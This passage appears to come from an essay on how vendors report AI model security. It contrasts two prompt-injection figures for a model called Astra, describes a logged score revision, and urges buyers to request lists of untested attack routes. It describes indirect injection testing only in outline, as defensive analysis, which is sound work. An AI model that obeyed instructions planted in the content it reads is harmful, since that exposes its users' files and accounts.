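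Astra scored 8.5% on the larger benchmark. In OpenAI's own automated test of indirect injection, it resisted 99.79% of attacks, an attack success rate of 0.21% per query. An advertisement could truthfully quote either figure, but the two would give readers very different opinions of the model.

Published results also need dates and corrections. The change log in OpenAI's card records that the company revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark 19 days after publication because it had configured the test wrongly. Security scores should have a similar log, with a new entry whenever the seller changes the model, its permissions or the test.

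The list of untested routes may be the hardest part to obtain, since a seller gains little by advertising it. A buyer can ask for it before signing the contract. If the list includes stolen passwords, the buyer knows to test its own sign-in procedures before giving the assistant access to the files.
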